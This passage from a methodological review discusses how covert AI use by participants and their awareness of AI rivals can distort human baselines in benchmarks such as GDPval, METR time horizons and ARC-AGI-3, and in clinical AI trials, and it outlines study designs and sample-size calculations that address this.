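Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) ran a follow-up on Prolific a few weeks later, reported in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*. They estimated that about a third of 168 workers had used a language model when the instructions did not mention AI, a slightly lower rate than in the earlier study. In a second experiment, with 720 workers, they varied the instructions and made it harder to copy the text. The estimated rate was 27.6 per cent with no restrictions and about 16 per cent when they asked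 people directly not to use AI and either showed the text as an image or disabled copying and pasting. A vaguer request for a summary "in your own words" made no detectable difference.

Some of the remaining 16 per cent may be false alarms, because in the first Prolific experiment the classifier flagged 9 per cent of the summaries by workers who had not copied any text. Asking people afterwards would have missed many real cases. Only 11 of the 31 workers who had almost certainly used AI admitted it. These 31 had either finished impossibly fast or pasted in fragments of ChatGPT's web page. Workers who had heard of studies that track AI use were no less likely to use it.

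Summaries that the classifier labelled as human also retained 6.2 per cent fewer of the important keywords when participants were directly asked not to use AI (p = 0.009). The request may have removed some AI-assisted work that the classifier would have missed, in which case the lower figure is closer to what people can do alone. Or it may have made honest participants more cautious about reusing the wording of the original. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but it shows that the wording of a ban can change the human baseline.

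These rates are too old to use as estimates for 2026. Veselovsky and colleagues expected them to go out of date quickly because workers were getting used to the tools and the tools were becoming easier to use without copying and pasting. Better evidence exists on how much work participants could now hand over. Belotti and colleagues tested language models on standard effort tasks, giving each model 20 examples of every task and counting an answer only if it was exactly right.

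| Task | Average accuracy of the 23 models (%) |
|---|---|
| Adding three numbers | 100.0 |
| Finding two numbers that sum to 10 | 97.6 |
| Decoding letters with a key | 94.1 |
| Continuing a number sequence | 90.0 |
| Copying distorted text | 77.4 |
| Copying a string of symbols | 37.0 |
| Counting zeros in a grid | 27.2 |
| Solving a small sudoku | 25.0 |

The lower averages offer limited reassurance, because people can choose a model that does better than average. The best model for each task solved 85 per cent of the sudokus, counted the zeros correctly 85 per cent of the time and copied 75 per cent of the symbol strings. Someone who used the best model for each task would get 93.1 per cent right across the eight tasks, compared with 82.5 per cent for someone who used the best single model throughout.

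Participants also have a financial incentive to use AI. At 25 cents per correct answer, someone who relied on GPT-5.4 would make an average profit of $3.92 on a set of 20, and even the least profitable model would leave them with $2.66. These figures show that covert use is profitable, but they don't measure how common it is. Many participants are honest, and some may not know which model to choose.

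### How covert use moves a human average

Suppose a share c of participants secretly submit an AI's answers, which score M on average, while everyone else works alone and scores H. If the people who cheat would also have scored H by themselves, the supposedly human average is

observed average = (1 − c) × H + c × M

In a hypothetical study, participants would score 60 working alone, the model being tested scores 90, and some participants secretly use that same model.

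| Share using AI covertly | "Human" average | Model's apparent lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 30 |
| 10% | 63 | 27 |
| 30% | 69 | 21 |
| 50% | 75 | 15 |

If a share c of participants rely on the model, the apparent gap between people and the model is (1 − c) times the true one, so the two seem more alike than they are. This also applies when people are better than the model. If people could count zeros with 90 per cent accuracy, and 30 per cent of them relied on a model that was right 27 per cent of the time, their average would fall to about 71 per cent. The measured gap would then be 44 points instead of 63. In practice, some participants would notice the bad answers and do the work themselves.

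Covert AI use can't reverse the order of the human and model scores if participants use the model under test, but it can if they use a better one. Suppose an older model under test scores 65 and people working alone average 60. If 30 per cent of participants use a newer model that scores 90, the "human" average rises to 69 and people appear to lead by 4 points.

A researcher who knew c and M could work backwards to H. With an observed average of 69, a model score of 90 and covert use by 30 per cent of participants, H = (69 − 27) ÷ 0.7 = 60. But the estimate of H falls from about 64 to 55 as c rises from 20 to 40 per cent. Given how few of the Prolific workers admitted to using AI, a survey at the end of a study is unlikely to narrow that range by much. The calculation also fails if the weakest participants are the most likely to cheat. If those 30 per cent would have averaged 45 alone, the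 AI's answers raise the observed average by 13.5 points instead of 9.

Covert AI use also hides changes in effort. Belotti and colleagues found that promising a model money did not change its accuracy, so participants who submit a model's answers will score much the same whatever the prize. If 30 per cent of a sample does this, an awareness effect of 5 points among the rest raises the overall average by only 3.5. But telling people about an AI rival might also prompt more of them to use AI. In the example above, a rise in covert use from 20 to 30 per cent would raise the average from 66 to 69, and a researcher could easily mistake those 3 points for compensatory rivalry.

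On Prolific, the summaries that the classifier identified as AI-written were much more alike than the others, scoring 45.6 on a measure of similarity, compared with 27.1. They also kept more of the important keywords (40.1 per cent, compared with 31.2 per cent). Using them as a human baseline would overstate both how well people summarize and how similar their summaries are.

### When unaided work gets worse

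A developer who refuses to join a study is missing from the sample, and a participant who secretly uses AI adds a score that doesn't measure unaided work. Lasting dependence is harder to detect. People may work alone as agreed, but H itself may have fallen because they are out of practice, as it may have for the Polish endoscopists.

Becker and colleagues warned in 2025 that developers with a lot of AI experience might seem to gain more from AI partly because they had become slower without it, just as a loss of skill among endoscopists would inflate the benefit measured in a colonoscopy trial. One of the trial's researchers, quoted on Simon Willison's blog, said that this made it hard to know the right baseline.

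The trial had too little data to test the idea. Only one developer initially reported more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor, and that person seemed to work about 25 per cent faster with AI. A second developer later told METR that they had misreported their experience and had also used Cursor for more than 50 hours. With both included, the gain was roughly zero.

Better data may be hard to get from volunteers, because developers who have lost practice and depend on AI are more likely to refuse to join a study that takes it away. A trial could therefore find that its participants still work well without AI even if many of the developers who declined no longer can.

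## Human baselines in AI benchmarks and contests

Benchmark makers can get human baselines by buying existing work, paying professionals to prepare work, timing people under supervision or bringing in members of the public. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used past projects bought from freelancers. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, used work collected from experienced professionals. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes how METR timed software engineers. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) measured how efficiently people solve unfamiliar puzzle games.

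None of the four papers reports what participants knew about the comparison with AI, so none can show whether that knowledge changed how they worked. But the way each team recruited and paid people suggests where such an effect could arise.

| Benchmark | Who supplied the human performance | Payment | AI tools | Done before the comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Freelancers with an average of 2,341 hours of work on Upwork | $15 to $200 per project | Not stated | Almost all |
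| GDPval | Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience | Amount not stated | Not stated | Based on past work but prepared for the benchmark |
| METR, general software tasks | Engineers with about five years' experience | Bonuses for success and speed | Barred | No |
| METR, eight-hour research tasks | The same pool of engineers | Similar incentives | Allowed | No |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 486 members of the public | $115 to $140 per session, plus $5 per game solved | No external tools | No |

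### Work that already existed

The Remote Labor Index contains 240 freelance projects, such as product animations, floor plans and browser games. An AI receives the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether its work is at least as good as the freelancer's. Mazeika and colleagues define the automation rate as the share of projects on which the AI meets this standard.

Most of the projects with a known date were less than five years old when the team collected them. A designer who finished an animation for a client in 2022 cannot have worked harder to beat an AI that researchers tested in 2025, so δ should be zero for that work. The exceptions, at most seven projects, come from a small batch that included some work commissioned for the benchmark. However, freelancers reported their hours and prices when they sold the projects, so knowing the buyer's purpose could have affected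 those figures.

Old work has other drawbacks as a baseline. The freelancers chose which samples to offer, and the team kept only projects where the human had fulfilled the brief, so the human success rate is 100 per cent even though freelancers sometimes fail to fulfil a brief. Some of the freelancers may also have used AI, so the baseline may not be purely human.

The judges knew which version was the human one, and their training covered common faults in AI work. That could have made them harsher on the AI, or more alert to faults they would have forgiven in a person. It probably mattered little in 2025, when 36 per cent of the AI deliverables were incomplete and 18 per cent had corrupted files. Mazeika and colleagues rechecked every AI success. They also looked for wrongly failed AI work in 50 random cases and found none. But the best automation rate has since risen from 2.5 per cent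 to 41.3 per cent, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports for Claude Fable 5.2. More decisions are now likely to be close, so a judge's attitude to AI could affect the result more often.

Reusing old results can also create a mismatch between the human's task and the AI's. *CogArena* (2026) tests AI agents on versions of published psychology experiments and takes most of its human scores from the original studies. It calculates 24 of its 31 numerical baselines from the original participants' data. But its pictures for one visual task are probably easier than the original photographs, so people would probably score higher on them than the baseline suggests. This makes the agents look better than they should on that task, even though the original participants could not have known about the comparison with AI.

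### Professionals preparing work for a benchmark

OpenAI accepted fewer than 10 per cent of the professionals who applied to contribute to GDPval, a benchmark that covers 44 occupations. Applicants had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. Those accepted each wrote a request for a piece of work based on their own job, such as a legal memo or a sales forecast, and supplied a finished version. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average.

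These professionals probably realised that the project involved AI, because OpenAI's models screened every submission for faults and the professionals were told to treat the models' feedback as suggestions. They may not have known, though, that their work would be compared with a model's. If they knew, professional pride could have led them to polish it.

The review process might also have raised the human baseline. Each task was reviewed by humans an average of five times and revised along the way. If the reviewers' comments improved the finished work as well as the request, the baseline would be better than what the same people normally produce. That would make the AI look worse by comparison, even if knowing about a rival had no effect on the workers.

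Other professionals from the same occupation then compared the unlabelled human and AI versions. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. The best model in October 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6 per cent of the comparisons.

Many of these judgements were close. Agreement between graders averaged 71 per cent. When another group of experts reviewed cases that GPT-5 had lost, about 23 per cent of their ratings favoured the model's version. A modest improvement in the human work could have changed many of these judgements.

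### Engineers against the clock

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans. Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. On the general software tasks, METR recorded engineers' screens and audio to prevent cheating and threw out attempts that used forbidden AI tools. The engineers worked on a platform built for testing AI agents, which may have given them a clue to the study's purpose. METR's own staff supplied the times for tasks lasting less than a minute, and they presumably knew what the times were for.

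METR paid a bonus to engineers who finished faster than others, so an AI rival may have less room to speed them up. The payment scheme also made it worthwhile to guess or give up early and move on to an easier task. If researchers had measured the engineers in the same way as the models, they would have found that the engineers could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours half the time. Kwa and colleagues would have expected that length to be about eight hours, since they paid people to spend up to eight hours on a task.

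A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes half the time. Kwa and colleagues estimate it by fitting

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

where t is the human time for a task, h is the model's horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ converts the result into a probability and equals one half when t = h. If every human time falls by 10 per cent, the estimated horizon falls by 10 per cent too. The strongest model in the study, OpenAI's o3, had a horizon of about 110 minutes, which would become 99.

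Horizons had doubled every 207 days on average, so a 10 per cent change in human time is equivalent to about a month of progress. It would not affect the growth rate if it applied equally to all the tasks. The one-month figure is only an average. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30. In that range, a 10 per cent change represents much less than a month of progress.

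Rivalry could even make the engineers look slower. METR averages only successful attempts, using the geometric mean. Suppose two engineers solve a task in 60 minutes each and a third gives up. The recorded time is 60 minutes. If knowing about an AI persuades the third to keep going and succeed after 240 minutes, the recorded time rises to

(60 × 60 × 240)^(1/3) ≈ 95 minutes

The extra effort makes the task seem longer, and any model that can do it looks more capable.

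Who does the tasks affects the baseline much more than any plausible change in how hard they try. On a handful of real problems from one of METR's code projects, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. At the growth rate Kwa and colleagues found, a factor of 5 corresponds to about 16 months of AI progress and a factor of 18 to about 28 months.

### Players in a test centre

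*ARC-AGI-3* gives people and AI systems the same small grid-based games without any instructions. They have to work out the rules and the goal for themselves. Ten people tried each game at a centre in San Francisco, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them had finished. For each level of a game, the human baseline is the number of moves taken by the upper-median player among those who completed it. The basic score for a level is

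score = (h / a)²

where h is the human baseline and a is the number of moves the AI took. An AI that needs twice as many moves as the baseline player therefore scores 25 per cent.

Players earned $5 for each game they solved but nothing extra for using fewer moves. Some still restarted levels to improve their solutions. If they had known that an AI would be scored on the number of moves, more of them might have planned carefully before acting. The baseline could therefore shift even if people were no better at working out the rules.

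The foundation excluded players who skipped quickly through the games, because it thought they had misunderstood the payment scheme. This exclusion is reasonable if the aim is to measure what motivated people can do. But if news of an AI rival had led some players to lose interest and skip ahead, the rule would have removed them and hidden the discouragement effect.

### What most reports leave out

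Reporting gaps are common well beyond these four benchmarks. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines and concluded that existing methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to establish reliably how people and models differ. They proposed a checklist for designing, carrying out and reporting a human baseline.

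Without such details, other researchers may be unable to reproduce a human score. Kang and colleagues compared their own results with the published human scores for three tests of visual question answering. On one test, their participants scored 87.5 per cent under the most favourable conditions, compared with a published score of 89.5. On another, called V\*, they scored 60.6 per cent, compared with a published 98.95. A model that scored 80 per cent on V\* would be about 19 points below the published human baseline and 19 points above the one Kang and colleagues measured.

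Those comparisons are rough because Kang's team used a sample of the questions, reduced each to two possible answers and did not let people zoom in. The team also points out that the original studies may have been careful even if their reports were brief.

*An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* (2026) is one of the few reports that describe what participants knew about the study. Its human baseline came from 300 medical students in Shandong, China, who were supervised while they answered questions from a set of 1,737. The students did not know the study's hypotheses or how well the models had done, so they could not have reacted to news that a model was far ahead, as people did in the contest with the robot arm. But they may still have known that researchers would compare them with an AI, so the precaution does not guarantee that δ was zero.

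### Programmers who knew they were racing an AI

Participants in the AtCoder World Tour Finals, an annual programming competition in Japan, know they are being compared with an AI. According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition*, contestants in the heuristic division look for the best possible solution to an open-ended problem, while those in the algorithm division look for exact solutions to mathematical problems. An OpenAI model entered the heuristic contest in 2025.

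The Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, won the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals with 1,812,272,558,909 points. OpenAI's model came second with 1,654,675,725,406, ahead of every other human finalist. GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions* puts Dębiak's lead at about 9.5 per cent, and Euronews (2025) reports that it was initially 5.5 per cent. The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* reports that the model led early, fell behind and caught up before Dębiak passed it at the last moment.

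If Dębiak's score had been 8.7 per cent lower, the model would have won. Rivalry with the model may explain the difference, but his remarks do not establish that he worked harder because of it. He declared afterwards that "humanity has prevailed (for now!)", so he clearly saw the match as more than a contest between individuals. GovTech also quotes him as "completely exhausted" and "barely alive", but ten hours of competition against some of the world's best programmers would be exhausting without an AI.

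The contest also had no comparison group that was unaware of the model. Finalists may already have been working so hard that δ could only be small. Even if the model's presence made Dębiak work harder, points in an optimization contest do not necessarily rise in proportion to effort, so the 8.7 per cent cannot be converted into an amount of extra work.

In 2026 an OpenAI system won the algorithm division. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* reports that it solved all five problems, including two that nobody else solved, and scored 8,300 points to the best human's 4,300. The result is not directly comparable with the 2025 one because the divisions test different skills.

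The organizers also offered money for beating the AI. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* lists a first prize of 1,000,000 yen and a "Humanity Prevails Award" of another 600,000 yen if the winner beat the AI. The algorithm division offered the same award. Any extra effort could therefore have come from the money as well as from rivalry.

The human contestants may also have been discouraged, since two hours into the algorithm contest none of them had solved more than one problem, while the AI had solved three. However, the best human would have needed 93 per cent more points to tie with the AI, a gap far larger than any awareness effect measured in a comparable task.

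### When a small shift changes the result

For benchmarks that report how often an AI's work matches or beats a person's, a simple model shows how much more a small awareness effect matters when the result is close. Let d be the average advantage of the AI's work over the human's, measured in standard deviations of the difference that judges perceive. If those differences follow a bell curve, and ties are ignored,

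win rate = Φ(d)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If knowing about the AI improves the human work by δ standard deviations, the win rate becomes Φ(d − δ). The table shows how much a change of 0.1 standard deviations would matter.

| Result | Reported rate (%) | Human work slightly better (%) | Human work slightly worse (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index, best agent in 2025 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
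| Remote Labor Index, Claude Fable 5.2 in 2026 | 41.3 | 37.5 | 45.2 |
| GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 in 2025 | 47.6 | 43.6 | 51.6 |

The same small change moves the 2025 Remote Labor Index score by about half a point, but it moves the GDPval score by four points, which can put the model above 50 per cent. The change could have causes other than workers knowing about the comparison. Most of the work in the Remote Labor Index is too old to have been affected by that knowledge, but a better or worse choice of samples would have the same effect on the score.

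Chance matters at least as much for benchmarks of this size. Mazeika and colleagues score agents on 230 of their projects, so a rate of 41.3 per cent has a margin of error of about 6 points either way. A larger benchmark would reduce that margin, but adding more people who all knew about the AI would not change δ.

It is also unclear what rate would count as matching people. Both benchmarks count ties along with the AI's wins in these figures. If an AI and a professional were equally good and judges called 10 per cent of comparisons a tie, the AI would win 45 per cent, and its reported rate would be 55 per cent. The Remote Labor Index is harder to interpret because its judges ask whether a client would accept the work. A second freelancer would sometimes fall short of the first, so a human-level AI should not be expected to reach 100 per cent. Giving some of the briefs to other freelancers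 and judging their work in the same way would provide a better target.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have become sensitive to the baseline as models have improved. At launch in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50 per cent. If the human players had needed 10 per cent fewer moves, its score would have been 0.41 per cent, and nobody would have drawn a different conclusion. By November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79 per cent on the standard setup. The same change in the human baseline would now lower the score to 64 per cent, because

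0.79 × 0.9² ≈ 0.64

If people had instead needed 10 per cent more moves, the score would have been about 96 per cent. These figures assume that the model finished every level and that the benchmark's caps on high scores made no difference. Any unfinished levels would score zero whatever the human baseline, so a less efficient group of human players would raise the total by less.

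## Study designs that recover an unperturbed human reference

A modest change in how people perform can now move a model's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 15 points, so researchers need human results that don't depend on what people knew about the AI. They can use work that people did before anyone planned the comparison, hide the comparison from people while they work, or tell only some of them and measure the difference. Most of the practical experience with these designs comes from hospitals. None of the studies below randomized whether people were told they were competing with an AI, though one came close by randomizing whether radiologists were told when they were checking an AI's work.

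### Work archived before the comparison

The simplest method is to test an AI on work that people finished before anyone planned the comparison, as the Remote Labor Index mostly does. This makes δ zero and rules out gaming. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) used this method to evaluate Google's mammography system. The study ran the system on mammograms that five British screening services had taken of 115,973 women in 2015 and 2016, and compared its decisions with those of the services' own readers.

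Because the cases were old, the team could also see who had turned out to have cancer. They counted every cancer found within 39 months, including those the readers had missed. By that standard, the first reader had flagged 43.7 per cent of the women with cancer, and the AI flagged 54.1 per cent. The first reader had cleared 95.2 per cent of the women without cancer, and the AI cleared 94.3 per cent. This design also avoids the laboratory effect, because the readers had been deciding about real patients.

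The main drawback is that the records may be out of date. When the team installed the system at two London services in 2023, with a threshold based on the older images, it recalled 11.3 per cent of women at one service and 12.3 per cent at the other. The first human readers recalled 3.8 and 5.3 per cent. The mix of patients and equipment had changed since 2016, and the readers' performance may have changed too. A human score from 2016 can therefore be wrong for 2023 even if it is free of any awareness effect.

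Studies of archived work take few resources if suitable records exist, but they are also limited to what people recorded at the time. In four of the five services, the second reader could see the first reader's decision, so the two decisions were not independent. The readers had not marked suspicious spots digitally either, so Kelly and colleagues could measure how well the AI located a cancer but could not compare this with the readers' performance.

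Some archived work comes from tests. In *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, the human results come from mandatory quality checks that British readers took between 2012 and 2023, and an AI read the same 600 cases in 2023. Readers who took the early tests were not competing with that AI, but they knew they were being tested, so their scores may include a Hawthorne effect.

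People who judge archived work can still favour one side if they know which work is the AI's. In *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults*, ten clinicians each reviewed 80 past patient visits. For each visit they saw a list of diagnoses and orders, without knowing whether it came from one of two models or from the original clinicians. *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China* reports a check on this kind of blinding, in which senior radiologists guessed whether a diagnosis came from an AI or a junior colleague. They were right 26.8 per cent of the time, wrong 24.9 per cent and unsure in the rest, so the blinding seems to have worked.

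### Silent trials

A silent trial uses live cases, so the human results are up to date. But hiding the AI's output removes the awareness effect only if the staff also don't know about the trial, and many silent trials don't conceal it from them.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a silent trial at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. From August to December 2020, clinicians treated patients as usual while a separate research team recorded the model's predictions. The clinicians could not see the predictions, but they knew about the model. The clinical team had discussed its benefits during development, and clinical experts had helped choose how sensitive it should be.

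In the trial, the model scored 0.50 on the new patients, down from 0.90 on earlier data. On this scale, 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the drop came from a change in the image file format. After the team fixed this, the model scored 0.85 on the same patients and 0.91 on a second group.

However, the trial did not produce a human baseline, because the researchers counted the clinicians' decision to operate as correct by definition. If knowing about the model had made the clinicians more willing to operate, the standard for judging the model would have changed without any visible change in a human score. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London that used an independent standard. The researchers hid predictions for 1,052 admissions from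 clinicians and compared them with how long the children actually stayed. This measured the model's accuracy, but not whether a clinician would have predicted better.

Breast screening suits silent trials better, because readers already record a decision that researchers can compare with the AI's. In 2023, Kelly and colleagues ran one at 12 London sites, with 9,266 cases. The staff probably knew about it, because the services must have told patients, 43 of whom opted out, and the researchers also studied how the sites worked.

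The AI typically finished within 18 minutes of the scan, about two days before the first human reading, so its results had time to reach the readers. But the national screening software could not record the AI's results automatically, which removed the most obvious way for readers to see them.

The scoring favoured the human readers. The researchers counted only cancers that doctors found as a result of that screening visit, and only the readers decided who came back for tests, so a cancer that the AI flagged but the readers missed counted as a false alarm. In the archived data, the AI caught 91.3 per cent of cancers by a similar standard, under which the readers' joint decision would have caught 100 per cent by definition. The trial also included only 73 cancers, too few for a precise comparison.

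In Birmingham, an AI ran silently beside the usual two readers for eight months, as Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues report in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting* (2024). The readers recalled 416 women, 78 of whom had breast cancer. The team also reviewed cases in which the AI and the readers disagreed. Such a review doesn't affect decisions already made, but readers who hear about cancers they missed may read later mammograms differently.

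A silent trial is harder to run when staff don't normally record the judgement that researchers want to compare. In *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results*, haematologists read patients' records and estimated whether a genetic test would find a harmful mutation. Doctors don't usually write down such estimates, so asking for one could make them suspect they are being compared with an AI.

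*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found that silent trials varied in their methods and lacked a common standard. It cites another review from the same year, by Tikhomirov and colleagues, which found inconsistent terminology and no formal guidance for silent evaluation in healthcare. Readers therefore can't assume that "silent" means the staff were unaware of the trial. *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that silent trials can test an AI's accuracy and technical reliability but can't directly show whether it would save pathologists time, because nobody uses its output.

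### Neutral descriptions with later disclosure

Researchers who recruit people for a test can't hide the study, but they can leave the AI out of the description. They might tell participants that their answers will help show how difficult the questions are, and explain the comparison with a model afterwards. This avoids rivalry and discouragement as long as participants don't guess that they are being compared with an AI. It also avoids the selection bias that arises when people decline to join because an AI is mentioned.

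Participants still know they are being studied, so any Hawthorne effect remains. They may also guess that an AI is involved, as most people in the auction did when they had read only that they would face "an opponent". Before revealing the study's purpose, researchers should therefore ask participants what they thought it was.

Later disclosure can also change the sample. If participants can withdraw their results once they hear about the AI, those with low scores may be more likely to do so. Suppose 100 people average 65, and ten of them, who average 45, withdraw. The other 90 average about 67, although nobody's performance has changed.

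### Randomizing what people know

To measure δ itself, researchers can tell a randomly chosen half of the participants about the AI. Everyone does the same tasks and knows that researchers are recording their work. One group also reads that a model will do the same tasks and that the researchers will compare the results. Then

estimated δ = average score of the aware group − average score of the unaware group

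Randomization makes the groups alike on average in everything except what they know. The Hawthorne effect should cancel out because both groups know they are being studied. If a share s of the unaware group guesses the purpose and reacts as the aware group does, the difference between the groups shrinks from δ to (1 − s) × δ. If δ is 5 points and 40 per cent guess, the researchers would measure a difference of 3 points. They could divide by 0.6 to recover the 5, but only if they have a good estimate of the share who guessed.

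If nobody in the unaware group guesses that they are being compared with an AI, the group's average already estimates H. The researchers then need δ only to correct other baselines in which everyone knew about the AI. That correction is reliable only if those baselines used similar tasks, stakes and instructions.

To recover an unperturbed human reference, an uplift study needs two control groups, one that knows other participants have an AI and one that doesn't. The difference between their results is δ_C. This comparison can't measure δ_T, because people who use an AI know about it. A sham AI can give the control group the same reason to expect help as participants with the real one, but the gaps described for the colonoscopy trials remain.

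Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, had four radiologists give a second opinion on mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The radiologists could see what the first reader had marked. The first reader was an AI in about half of the cases and a radiologist in the rest, and the researchers separately randomized whether the second reader learned which it was. When the first reader was an AI, the radiologists corrected its errors in 19.1 per cent of readings if they knew this and in 13.6 per cent if they did not.

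The difference is 5.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.6 to 10.3. The interval treats every reading as independent, so it is probably too narrow for a study with only four second readers. The radiologists were checking the AI's work rather than competing with it. Even when the source was hidden, they knew that an AI had done some of the first readings.

Sossavi and colleagues could switch the same radiologist between the two conditions from case to case. Researchers studying rivalry can't do that, because people who have heard about a rival can't forget it. In the ultimatum game experiments, people who had trained an AI kept rejecting unfair offers after they knew the training had ended. Each person therefore has to stay in one group or do the unaware condition first, but then practice could be mistaken for δ.

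### How many people it takes

Let d be the awareness effect divided by the standard deviation of people's scores. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the 5 per cent significance level, a study needs about

n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of detection. Detecting a shift of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 390 people per group, and detecting a shift of 0.5 takes about 63. If scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, these shifts are 3 and 7.5 points, and detecting a shift of 5 points would take about 140 people.

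Most human baselines are too small for this. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running human uplift studies. The 16 studies they discussed had from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110, and only three had more than 1,000. The table gives the smallest awareness effect that samples of various sizes could reliably detect if researchers told half the participants about an AI rival. The figures are approximate, and slightly too low for the smallest samples.

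| Sample | People | Smallest detectable effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 2025 developer trial | 16 | 1.4 |
| Physicians in Microsoft's 2025 study | 21 | 1.2 |
| Median study discussed with Paskov and colleagues | 110 | 0.5 |
| Medical students in the psychiatry study | 300 | 0.3 |
| Players of ARC-AGI-3 | 486 | 0.25 |

A small study that finds no awareness effect is weak evidence that there isn't one. With 55 people in each group, the 95% interval extends about 0.37 standard deviations on either side of the estimate. If the standard deviation is 15 points, that is more than 5 points, which is enough to reverse many close comparisons.

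*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance level of 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, which raises the number of people needed to detect a shift of 0.2 to about 670 per group. Testing an interaction, such as whether hearing about a comparison affects people with an AI differently from people without one, takes about four times the sample, according to the same paper.

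Researchers can reduce these sample sizes by testing everyone before telling anyone about the AI. If the correlation between people's earlier and later scores is r, adjusting for the earlier score multiplies the required sample size by 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.7, the 390 people per group become about 200. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends measuring people's performance before randomization and adjusting for it.

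### Separate sites, staggered rollouts and earlier records

People at the same workplace talk, so if researchers tell half of a team about an AI, the rest may soon find out. Researchers can avoid this by telling everyone at some sites and nobody at others. Stanford's colonoscopy evaluation similarly used other units for comparison, but did not assign them at random.

The cost is a larger sample. People at one site tend to resemble each other, so each extra person there provides less new information. With m people at each site and a correlation of ρ between colleagues' scores, the required sample grows by a factor of

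1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 20 people per site and a correlation of only 0.05 within sites, the required sample size grows by a factor of 1.95. Detecting a shift of 0.2 standard deviations would take about 760 people, or 38 sites, in each condition. With only a few sites, a difference in management or workload could easily be mistaken for an awareness effect.

A staggered rollout may be cheaper. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that companies often introduce a technology in phases anyway, so researchers could use the sites still waiting for it as a comparison group. But staff at those sites may already know the AI is coming. In the Indian soil programme, farmers who lost the public lottery changed how they farmed before anyone had received a test result.

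Researchers could turn this to their advantage by randomizing when each site hears about the AI, separately from when the AI arrives. Before any site has the AI,

estimated δ = (change at sites that have heard) − (change at sites that have not)

If average scores rise from 65 to 69 at sites that have just heard an AI is coming, and from 65 to 66 at sites that haven't yet heard, the estimated effect is 3 points. This design adjusts for seasonal changes that affect all sites equally, but rumours reaching the second group would shrink the estimate. The effect of hearing that an AI is coming may also be larger than the effect of hearing about a test. The employer has to keep the plan quiet at some sites, possibly for longer than it would like or the law allows.

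An even cheaper design compares workers with their own earlier records. This removes differences between people, but anything else that changed in the meantime could be mistaken for δ. The Polish endoscopists' detection rate fell after an AI was introduced, but their workload had also risen sharply. Records from several earlier periods help because they show how much performance usually varies. If a team's monthly average normally moves by 4 points, a 4-point rise after an announcement is weak evidence that the announcement had an effect.

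### What practitioners recommend and what researchers have tested

The experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed in July and August 2025 thought blinding participants was often impossible, because people can tell whether they are talking to an AI. Researchers can keep graders from knowing which group produced the work, but participants' expectations will still affect how they perform. The experts also worried that control participants might secretly use AI. One said that control patients in a drug trial probably can't get the drug, whereas control participants with internet access can easily open a chatbot.

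Suggested safeguards include monitoring control participants, lending them restricted laptops, blocking websites and keeping the groups apart. Another suggestion is an amnesty after the study, in which participants could admit to breaking the rules without losing money, so that researchers could exclude their data. Paying people for good results makes an experiment more realistic, but it also gives control participants a reason to cheat.

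*Principles and Guidelines* lists compensatory rivalry and resentful demoralization among the threats to a trial. Its 33 guidelines include giving control participants a placeholder interface with the AI features disabled, logging how much effort people make, and stating who was blinded. Another recommends offering controls the AI after the study. That might reduce resentment, but only if controls hear about the offer in advance, and telling them would also reveal the AI. None of the guidelines recommends randomizing what controls are told. No trial has yet tested whether following the framework improves research.

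Researchers have tested some of these remedies, but mostly for other purposes.

| Remedy | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Asking people not to use AI and making copying harder | In a randomized test on Prolific, estimated use fell from 27.6 to about 16 per cent |
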